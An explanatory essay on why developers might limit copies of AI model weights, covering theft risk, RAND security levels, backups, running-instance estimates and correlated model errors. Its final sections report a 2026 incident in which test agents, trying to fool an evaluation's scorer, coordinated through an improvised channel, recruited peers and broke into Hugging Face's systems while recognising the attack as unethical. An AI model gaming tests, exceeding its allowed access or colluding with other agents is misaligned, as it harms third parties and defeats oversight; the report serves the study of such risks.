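# Why a developer might limit the copies of an AI system, and what the limits cost

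## What counts as a second copy

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer file. Whoever has the file can duplicate it in minutes, run it on many machines at once or post it on the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their strongest models and sell access to them as an online service. Other developers, including several of the largest Chinese ones, publish theirs for anyone to download. Supporters of limits argue that more copies, or more people who have one, raise the risk of theft, misuse and loss of control, and that nobody can recall a published file. Supporters of wide release answer that limits make AI more expensive, concentrate it in a few companies and prevent outside scientists from doing research that requires the file itself. The two sides often mean different things by "copies".

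### Weights, checkpoints and instances

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out arbitrary, and during training a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, describes the weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. RAND notes that a thief who had the weights would need only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is how its numbers connect. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

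The size of the file depends on the number of weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Moonshot stores most of them as four-bit numbers, or half a byte each, which gives about 1.4 terabytes (TB). The files came to about 1.56 TB when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them, and most of the difference comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision. Kimi K3 is relatively large. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop.

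A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights that the developer saves during training. Engineers can resume training from a checkpoint after a crash, and some checkpoints become products. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers its V4 Pro model as two separate downloads, a "base" version and a finished one, with their weights stored at different precision. Two files that people call "the same model" can therefore behave differently. Anyone who writes a rule about copies has to decide whether it covers a nearly finished checkpoint.

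To run a model, an operator loads the weights from disk into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). An instance is one session or agent that uses those loaded weights. Many instances can share one copy, because answering a question normally leaves the weights unchanged. *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide for vLLM, a free program that runs language models, includes a configuration in which each eight-chip machine holds one copy of the weights and handles up to 96 requests at a time.

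### What training costs and what copying costs

Barnett writes that training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives similar figures of tens of thousands of GPUs for training and a few dozen for each running copy. Training takes more GPUs because the developer has to put an enormous body of text through the model (rumoured to exceed 10 TB for OpenAI's GPT-4) and keep correcting the weights. A running copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights and work out one reply after another.

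OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited by the news site Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A single chip would take more than 6,000 years to do the same work. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The largest AI supercomputers have since grown to more than 100,000 chips, with hardware worth billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

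Running even the largest published model is a small job by comparison. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or on at least 16 of the smaller B200s. Nvidia's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, allots 32 of the older H200s to one copy. Hyperstack, which rents out such chips, used 32 H100s, which are older still, at $64 an hour, and had the model answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software. Hyperstack's account is partly an advertisement and covers a single run, but the memory arithmetic supports it, since 32 chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 2,560 gigabytes, enough for the weights and the working data of the conversations. At that price, a full year costs about $560,000.

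Some large models can be trained with far fewer than tens of thousands of chips. The Korean developers of A.X K2, a model with 688 billion weights, planned their main training run around about 70 days on 512 B200s (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The gap between the number of chips needed for training and for running is smaller in such a case, but it remains, since Kimi K3 is four times as large as A.X K2 and runs on 16 B200s.

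Copying needs no AI chips at all, only a disk and a connection. Take a file of 1 TB and a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre:

- 1 TB is 10¹² bytes, and with eight bits to the byte that makes 8 × 10¹² bits.
- The link carries 10¹⁰ bits per second.
- 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Kimi K3 would take about 21 minutes over the same link. Real transfers run somewhat below the rated speed, and 1 TB would take 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. That is still about one hundredth of the time OpenAI spent training GPT-4. Whoever makes the copy also needs no training data and no knowledge of how to build a model.

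### Six ways a second copy comes to exist

The simplest case is a stored duplicate, where someone copies the weights file to another disk as a backup, to supply another data centre, or to steal it. An operator creates an extra instance by starting another session, either using weights already in memory or loading them again on more chips.

A developer can also release the weights or hand them to someone else. Customers can use Amazon's Nova models only through the company's own cloud, but they can rent or download Ergo, a model of 1.1 trillion weights, as ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) explains. Customers who rent Ergo depend on Amazon to keep the service going, while those who have downloaded it can run it for as long as the hardware lasts. Users may also train Kimi K3 further and run the result themselves, as Leung reported in *Moonshot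 AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026).

Rivals can get a similar model without access to the original file. In distillation, they train a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable one. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities but has its own weights, so it is a copy only in a loose sense. In an independent rebuild, another developer starts from scratch and reaches a similar level. According to RAND, this requires the chips, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into the first model. Chips become less of an obstacle to matching any given model over time. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. GPT-4 was by then more than two and a half years old, so the figure shows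 how quickly it becomes feasible to match an old frontier model, but is weak evidence of who can match the current ones.

Self-replication means that an AI system makes and starts a working copy of itself without human help. It would have to obtain computers, move its weights onto them and get the copy running. Barnett says that future systems may be able to do this, and that some of them might spread widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale harm.

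| How the copy arises | Who makes it | Can the developer stop it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored duplicate | The developer, a cloud partner or a thief | Yes for its own; theft only through good security | The developer can delete its own files but cannot prove that none remain |
| Extra instance | Anyone who can run the weights | Yes, on machines it controls | Yes, by ending the session |
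| Release or handover | The developer | Yes, by keeping the weights | Not after a public release; perhaps in part after a handover to a few |
| Distillation | Anyone who can collect enough outputs | In part, by restricting access | No |
| Independent rebuild | Another developer | No | Not by the first developer |
| Self-replication | The AI system | In part, by confining it | Only if people can find every copy and shut it down |

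The answers about undoing a copy depend largely on how hard it is to prove that a file is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in many checkpoints. Barnett argues that tamper-proof logs would not be enough, because someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, by measuring physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer, whose word is in doubt, could do this more easily than any outsider. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to preserve the option of halting AI development, so he looks for proof that would satisfy a rival state. A company that wants fewer copies for its own security needs less proof. It has to know its systems well enough to find the files, which is demanding, but it does not have to convince anyone else.

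After a public release, what counts as a second copy no longer matters. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The developer may still attach conditions to the release. Amazon's licence for Ergo, for example, restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Such terms govern what people may do with the file but don't remove the copies they hold. Altered versions also appear quickly. Within months of Kimi K3's release, vLLM's guide linked to a version of the weights that a group called Eco-Tech had posted for a different make of chip.

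### The number of copies and the number of holders

A holder is a person or organisation that can run the weights, change them or pass them on without anyone's permission. A developer with a thousand copies in its own data centres is one holder. If it deletes all but one copy and posts that one on a public website, thousands of others may become holders within a week.

A cap on copies and a cap on holders therefore restrict different things. A cap on copies affects how many places a thief can try and, if it includes copies in use, how much work the model can do at once. Under a cap of two copies, the developer could still give the second to anyone it liked. A cap on holders affects proliferation, the spread of a capability to more people who can each decide how to use it and whether to remove its safeguards, but a single permitted holder could still run a million instances. Distillation and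 independent rebuilding add holders of similar capabilities even if the original developer never makes another copy. Self-replication doesn't fit this distinction well, because the new copy might run where no person or organisation controls it.

In practice, even the holders can be hard to count. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the weights of some of the most closely guarded models are on other companies' machines. Whether a cloud partner counts as a holder depends on what its staff can access and what its contract permits. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models in its own products. Handing the weights to a small, known group raises a similar difficulty. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading beyond such a group but would find it extremely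 hard to verify that no member had made a further copy.

### Why a literal one-copy rule is hardly practised

Developers make many copies long before they consider a release. To train a large model in a reasonable time, they typically copy the weights onto many sets of chips, give each set a different portion of the data and combine the resulting corrections. They also save checkpoints during training. If a developer kept only one copy, a failed disk could destroy work worth tens of millions of dollars.

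Serving customers adds more copies. In one arrangement in vLLM's guide, one eight-chip machine processes incoming requests, another generates the replies, and each loads the full weights. If the operator adds two more machines to generate replies, the service runs on 32 chips and has four complete copies in memory, besides the files they were loaded from. The guide recommends more than one machine for production traffic. Under a strict one-copy rule, the operator could serve only as much traffic as a single set of chips could handle, and would lose the service whenever that set failed.

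Neither Barnett's paper nor these guides describe a developer that has kept a model to one copy or declined to train a second model of the same kind. Such a developer may still exist, since these are only a few sources, but common practice is the opposite. DeepSeek sells V4 in a Pro version and a smaller Flash version, Kimi K3 followed K2, and A.X K2 followed A.X K1. Even OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, an early and much-discussed case of restraint, limited who could obtain the weights and when, but not how many copies OpenAI itself could keep.

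## Stored copies and the risk of theft

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so a developer that keeps many copies has to guard all of them. Each copy has its own location, administrators, network connections and encryption keys, and a lapse in securing any of these can expose the weights. In its 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND listed 38 kinds of attack, and one entry was the existence of an additional, less secure copy.

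### How the risk grows with the number of copies

Let p be the chance that thieves steal a given copy within a year, and assume that the fate of one copy has no bearing on the fate of the others. A copy then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n copies do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of losing at least one is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy independently has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 2% with one copy, about 4% with two, about 18% with ten and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, because there is no public record of thefts to estimate it from. While the total risk is small, doubling the copies roughly doubles it. Keeping one copy for ten years carries the same risk as keeping ten copies for one year, about 18%, which matters for retired models that developers preserve.

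Real copies are rarely independent. Suppose the developer runs the same access-control software at every site. Thieves have a 1% chance each year of breaking that software, which would expose every copy, and each copy carries another 1% risk of its own. One copy then has a total risk of about 2%, as before, but ten copies have about 10.5% instead of 18%. The formula overstates the danger of extra copies because a thief gains nothing by stealing the same file ten times. But cutting ten copies to one would leave the shared 1% in place. If all the risk came from the shared software, cutting copies would not reduce it, and the developer would do better to fix the software.

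Some copies are also better guarded than others. If nine copies each have a 0.1% risk of theft and a tenth, perhaps on a forgotten research server, has a 10% risk, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 10.8%. Deleting one of the nine well-guarded copies lowers that to 10.7%, while deleting the poorly guarded one lowers it to 0.9%. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows where the worst-guarded copy is.

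The number of copies can also affect p itself, because a security team that watches ten sites has less time for each than a team that watches two. This is probably the best argument for keeping few copies, and it fits the advice RAND collected from security specialists.

### RAND's five levels and its advice on copies

RAND interviewed 32 experts: six from national security agencies, six from the information security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers in that class and all weaker ones, though RAND claims only that this is plausible for SL5.

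| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Keep weights on servers only, and check every copy on the network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the company's own staff | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places, and approve each new full copy |
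| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Keep weights on physically separate systems, with hardware that caps how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut the weights off from outside networks entirely, except those in production use |

RAND's main advice on copies, at SL2, is to move them all onto a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. It calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security, since a company can't restrict or monitor a copy it doesn't know about. Researchers at SL2 may still copy the weights to another server for their work, provided the same rules cover the new copy and the company either blocks stray copies or regularly searches for them. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve every new full copy in advance, though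 the developer may still keep separate copies for training, research and production.

RAND treats making a copy as a decision that needs a reason, but sets no maximum number of copies. That seems right, because a cap of five would still allow four safe copies and one dangerously insecure copy, whereas an approval process at least makes someone ask who will guard the next copy.

Another measure at SL3 is to limit how much data can leave the server that holds the weights. In RAND's example, researchers can send in any code and data, but only 400 kilobytes an hour can come out. At that rate, copying 1 TB would take about 285 years, compared with 13 minutes over an ordinary data-centre link. RAND warns that part of the file, or a lower-precision version, may be nearly as useful as the whole, and advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. A file one-tenth the size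 would still take about 28 years to copy. The limit also makes some research harder, because popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) needs full access to the weights. Researchers who want to use it would have to work on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Some of the experts considered a cap on output extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its model without drastically cutting that number, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

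Applying the formula for copies to people shows why the first group cares so much about headcount. If each authorised person had a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or letting a thief in, the total annual risk would be about 2% with twenty people and about 63% with a thousand. These numbers are also invented, and the second group could answer that most staff don't need access that makes theft possible. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a partial compromise between the two positions. It allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Everybody else uses the model through an interface that doesn't give them access to the file.

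RAND's levels rest on expert judgement, which is less certain for the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's advice to centralise copies comes from the levels on which the experts agreed most.

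### The early leaks and the record since

According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cites press reports on LLaMA, a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The headline RAND cites for the Mistral leak described the model as nearing GPT-4's performance.

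Both companies also published models on purpose. The technology news site VentureBeat reported in late 2023 that Meta had released the weights of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, four months after the leak, and that Mistral had just posted a new model as a bare download link. The leaks prove that weights can get out and remain in circulation, but they are weaker evidence about companies that never intend to publish their weights and organise their security accordingly.

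The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims do not reliably notice and report such thefts. RAND found that the most capable attackers usually stay undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

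The case for guarding copies is strongest for a developer's newest and most capable model, and weakens as others catch up. A thief gains a great deal from a model that is far ahead of the free ones, especially as the thief can remove its safeguards, but little from one that is no better. Some people doubt that a theft would matter much. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that worrying about leaked weights was "too late", because free models were already out and catching up quickly. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued in a policy brief that open weights should be judged by the danger they add to what closed models and older technologies already make possible, and that the evidence of added danger was limited. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said that the open models of the time didn't pose the biggest risks that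 concerned his company, but that he spent almost half his time protecting the weights of its own model.

Even if a developer secured the weights file perfectly, thieves could still steal its algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. RAND examined these in a follow-up to the 2024 study. A company can centralise its weights, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so it is much harder to contain.

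### What companies had achieved by 2026

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 was still a plan in 2026, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) set out a first draft of requirements on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The group wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It started with the slowest items, such as buildings and chips, because a company can't add those at short notice.

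The attacker considered in the draft has resources comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. To protect the weights from this attacker, Thiergart and colleagues would keep them in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved code, each inside a single facility. A developer may have more than one enclave, but staff would have to carry anything as large as a full set of weights between them on encrypted physical media, because the enclaves' connections would be deliberately too slow to transfer it. This could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, because the sites would need to exchange large updates constantly. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates by courier once a day, and they list the problem as an open question.

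Confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data protected even while working on it, is not yet a complete defence against theft. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique, but RAND judged it not yet fit for production. Chips on sale in 2026 offer some of this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, however, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's main processor for part of it, and the makers' security promises exclude physical attacks on the hardware. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still counts protecting weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

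Companies' claims are more modest. Anthropic has its own scale, and its ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of these attackers: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard is close to RAND's SL3. It does not cover states that develop new methods specifically to attack Anthropic, and the company expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft later. The reviewers complained that Anthropic gave only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to security and no measurable threshold, so outsiders have little to check the claim against.

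Other public statements are harder to place on the scale because they describe who may hold or open the weights without specifying which attackers the company expects to stop. In 2023 OpenAI said that it didn't distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, and Meta promised to limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to staff whose jobs required it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers commit to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

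Even SL3 may still have been hard for part of the industry to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible kinds of attack. RAND envisages that companies could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. A developer at SL3 would be hard for criminals to steal from, but RAND's definition of the level does not include protection against leading state-backed groups.

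Competition may explain part of the gap. Security costs money and slows research, so a company that spends more on it than its rivals may fall behind. For this reason, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) questions whether voluntary commitments are enough. It also warns that very strict government requirements could shut out small firms and hold back innovation.

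### Reasons to keep more than one copy

The simplest reason to keep more than one copy is that files get lost. If each copy has a 2% chance per year of being destroyed by fire, hardware failure or a mistake, and the copies are independent, the chance of losing all n in a given year is 0.02^n. The 2% figure is invented, as are the numbers in the table, which compares this risk with the risk of theft.

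| Copies | Chance that thieves steal at least one in a year | Chance of losing every copy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 18% | practically zero |

The second copy cuts the risk of loss by a factor of fifty and doubles the risk of theft. A fourth or fifth copy barely reduces the risk of loss any further, but it gives thieves another place to steal from. It also matters whether the copies are independent, because a fire can destroy two copies in the same building and one careless administrator may be able to erase both. A developer with three copies in separate places gets most of the benefit of backups.

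A backup can also be much safer than a copy in use. Nobody needs to run it, so the developer can encrypt it and disconnect it from every network. At the top of RAND's scale, though, preventing theft conflicts with preserving the backup, because the developer may keep no spare way of recovering an encryption key. This removes one route for thieves, but the copy becomes unusable if the key is lost.

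A developer needs more copies to serve customers than to keep backups, and it can't lock the customer-serving copies away. With several sites, it can switch traffic away from one that fails, answer faster in distant regions, and use whatever chips it can get. RAND accepts that most commercial uses need constant online access, which limits how far a developer can isolate its model. RAND's security level SL3 allows for production copies, and under SL4 a whole data centre can be one protected system, as long as the developer controls what leaves it.

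Storing copies with several cloud companies raises the risk of theft more than storing them in several of the developer's own buildings, since each cloud brings its own staff, software and suppliers. At SL3, RAND recommends machines that the developer shares with no other customer, and suppliers whose security matches the developer's own. At SL4, it suspects that standard cloud service won't be enough and that the developer would need at least a separate room for its hardware. A developer that wants SL4 with three cloud partners would have to negotiate and inspect a special arrangement with each. Because each added partner directly raises the expense, a company might reasonably decide to put its strongest model in fewer places than its older ones.

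Thiergart and colleagues expect serving customers to become less of a reason to keep many copies of a model. They designed the draft mainly for a company close to automating AI research, where most of the value may come from using the model internally. Such a company could keep its best model in one or two enclaves and sell access to a weaker one.

Government customers may want a copy on their own premises, especially for classified work that can't go through a company's servers. RAND lists on-premises use, where a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the five settings in which a developer has to protect weights. This copy may be at least as secure as the developer's own, because SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top secret material, which some government sites already provide and AI companies generally don't. But the developer loses direct control and has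 to trust another organisation's guards and records. According to *AI Security Priorities*, chips that enforce weight protection in hardware could eventually allow developers to place models in highly sensitive national security settings where today's protected computing isn't strong enough.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Deleting extra copies reduces the risk of theft, but only from then on. A copy stored for ten years with a 2% risk of theft each year has an 18% chance of having been stolen already, and deleting the original does not remove the thief's duplicate.

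Deletion is also hard to prove. An inspector can watch a company wipe a disk but can't confirm that no other copy exists. Barnett argues that once other states know about a model, a developer may be unable to convince them that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Copies left over from training make this even harder.

Encryption could make the task smaller. If a developer had encrypted every copy with a single key, it could make them all useless at once by destroying the key. It would still have to prove to an inspector that nobody had copied the key, which is smaller than the weights, or saved a decrypted version of the weights. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, which creates an opportunity to save such a version.

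Barnett concludes that once a developer has trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, governments should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for attempts to move the weights elsewhere. He adds that even this may come too late if somebody took a copy before the monitoring began. He would rather governments prevent the training of such models, which he considers far less burdensome than containing them afterwards.

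## Many running instances of one model

A developer that keeps its model's weights secure can still run an enormous number of instances. Nobody outside the company gains a copy, so the dangers differ from those of theft. Many instances can do more work than a few, including harmful work, and they tend to make the same mistakes because they use the same weights. How serious these dangers are depends partly on how many instances the available chips can run.

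### Estimating the number of instances

A rough estimate needs the number of chips available, the number that it takes to run one copy of the weights, and the number of sessions that each loaded copy can serve at once:

instances = (chips ÷ chips per copy) × sessions per copy

Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, and each copy of its model uses 50 chips and serves 100 sessions at once. The developer can load 1,000 copies and run 100,000 sessions. These numbers are invented, but they aren't unrealistically high. The vLLM configuration for Kimi K3 described earlier handles up to 96 requests on eight chips, which would be up to 600,000 requests on 50,000 chips.

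The number of sessions per copy varies most, because each session uses memory for the text it is working on. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimates the number for a chip he expects a leading AI company to design by 2027. A model with 10 trillion weights would fill 5 TB of the chip's 17.8 TB of memory. After a small reserve, 11 TB would remain, enough for 440 sessions with an average length of 20,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). A thousand such chips could run 440,000 sessions. Doubling the average session length would roughly halve the number of sessions.

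Dean forecasts that the leading company will run 300,000 instances for AI research in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of that year, although his summary puts the later figure at about a million. These instances would use only 6% of the company's computing power. He calls his estimates of how companies will divide their chips a best guess.

Other estimates are much higher. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky imagined that somebody builds an AI system around 2036 that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do from a computer. He calculated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the training hardware to be able to run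 "millions of instances", each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the size of the chip clusters projected for about 2027.

Much of the gap arises because the estimates count different things. Dean's instances would think about 20 times as fast as a person, so 300,000 of them would do the work of about 6 million at human speed. If the company used all its chips this way instead of 6%, the figure would be about 100 million. That is an overestimate, since the 6% would mostly be chips designed for running models, but it is within a factor of ten of Karnofsky's number. Karnofsky also assumes that the developer still has its training chips or can afford to rent them for another year. The equivalent number of human workers is also uncertain because it depends on how fast a person is assumed to think. A system that produces 10 million tokens a second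 is equivalent to a million people if a person thinks at ten tokens a second, or to 10 million at one token a second.

The number of copies would fall if models needed more computation for each task. Recent models often work through a problem at length before they answer, and letting them work longer can improve the results. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if a model uses 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many copies. Amodei's millions of copies would become tens of thousands, or the developer could run the same number at one hundredth of the speed. Ord's argument applies if future progress comes mainly from computation at the time of use. If developers instead put the extra computation into training, the finished model could take no more computation to run than before.

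Companies have published few counts of the instances they run. Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents on one internal platform in September 2026. An agent is an instance that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a set of security tests in July 2026. Both figures are far below the forecasts, but each covers only part of one company's internal use and leaves out customers' sessions.

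### Why instances share their flaws

Two instances of a model can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each token partly at random and the instances may have different instructions or conversation histories. Having several instances vote or check one another tends to cancel out mistakes that come from this variation, but not mistakes that come from the weights. If training has left a model with a false belief or a tendency to overlook a certain kind of bug, every instance has the same weakness. A prompt that gets one instance to ignore its safeguards will also probably work on the others.

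A second instance is therefore a weaker check than it appears. As an invented example, suppose a model reviews faulty programs and misses the fault in 10% of them. If a second reviewer's misses were independent of the first's, both would miss the fault in only 1% of the programs. But if 8% of the programs have a kind of fault that the model can't recognise, and it misses the fault in another 2% by chance, two instances would both miss the fault in about 8.04% of the programs, and a hundred instances would all still miss it in 8%. The real value of a second instance depends on how many of a model's errors are repeatable.

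Even people who write programs separately make many of the same mistakes. Software engineers had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program independently, and a computer took the majority answer, the teams' errors would rarely coincide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each on one million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than independence would predict, and eight failed together in two cases. Different people went wrong on the same inputs because some inputs were harder to handle.

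Different language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These models are all more than a year old, so the 60% may not hold for current ones. Still, a second model disagreed with the first model's wrong answer often enough to be of some use as a check.

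### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and Redwood Research study risks from AI, and the three investigators took no payment from OpenAI for this work. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

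The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, as it says they should in most of its training and testing. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible; no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. One agent posted a request for help on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents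 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 components of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single component to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

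Having so many agents made it more likely that at least one would find a way in. Suppose that each agent independently had a one in 10,000 chance of making a crucial discovery. A hundred agents would have a 1% chance of making it at least once, while 30,000 would have a 95% chance. The message board made each discovery available to all the agents. On 10 July, a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in.

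The group could also lose members and keep working. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. One of the main coordinators assigned certain agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their working budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent working alone that took the same risk and failed would have had no way to use what it had learned.

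Work could also continue when an agent was running out of budget. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the coordinator that assigned the recruiters, and at its busiest it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

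Wijk and colleagues believe the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. They base this on the records, and no controlled comparison with a smaller group supports it. The agents also duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict. A few agents made the most important discoveries, so a much smaller group might have got quite far with some luck.

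Running many agents did not correct their mistaken belief about how they would be scored. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, the agents came to believe that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the correct answers, but they thought they couldn't use them, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI had no such scorer, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers. The agents were reading one another's messages, so the mistake may have spread between them rather than arising separately in each.

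The agents did not restrain one another either. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this behaviour carried over to improvised channels.

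### Switching instances off

A developer can end any session on its own machines, but not sessions running on weights that somebody else has downloaded or that an agent has copied to another computer. The incident partly supports this reply. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because these agents had stopped and partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

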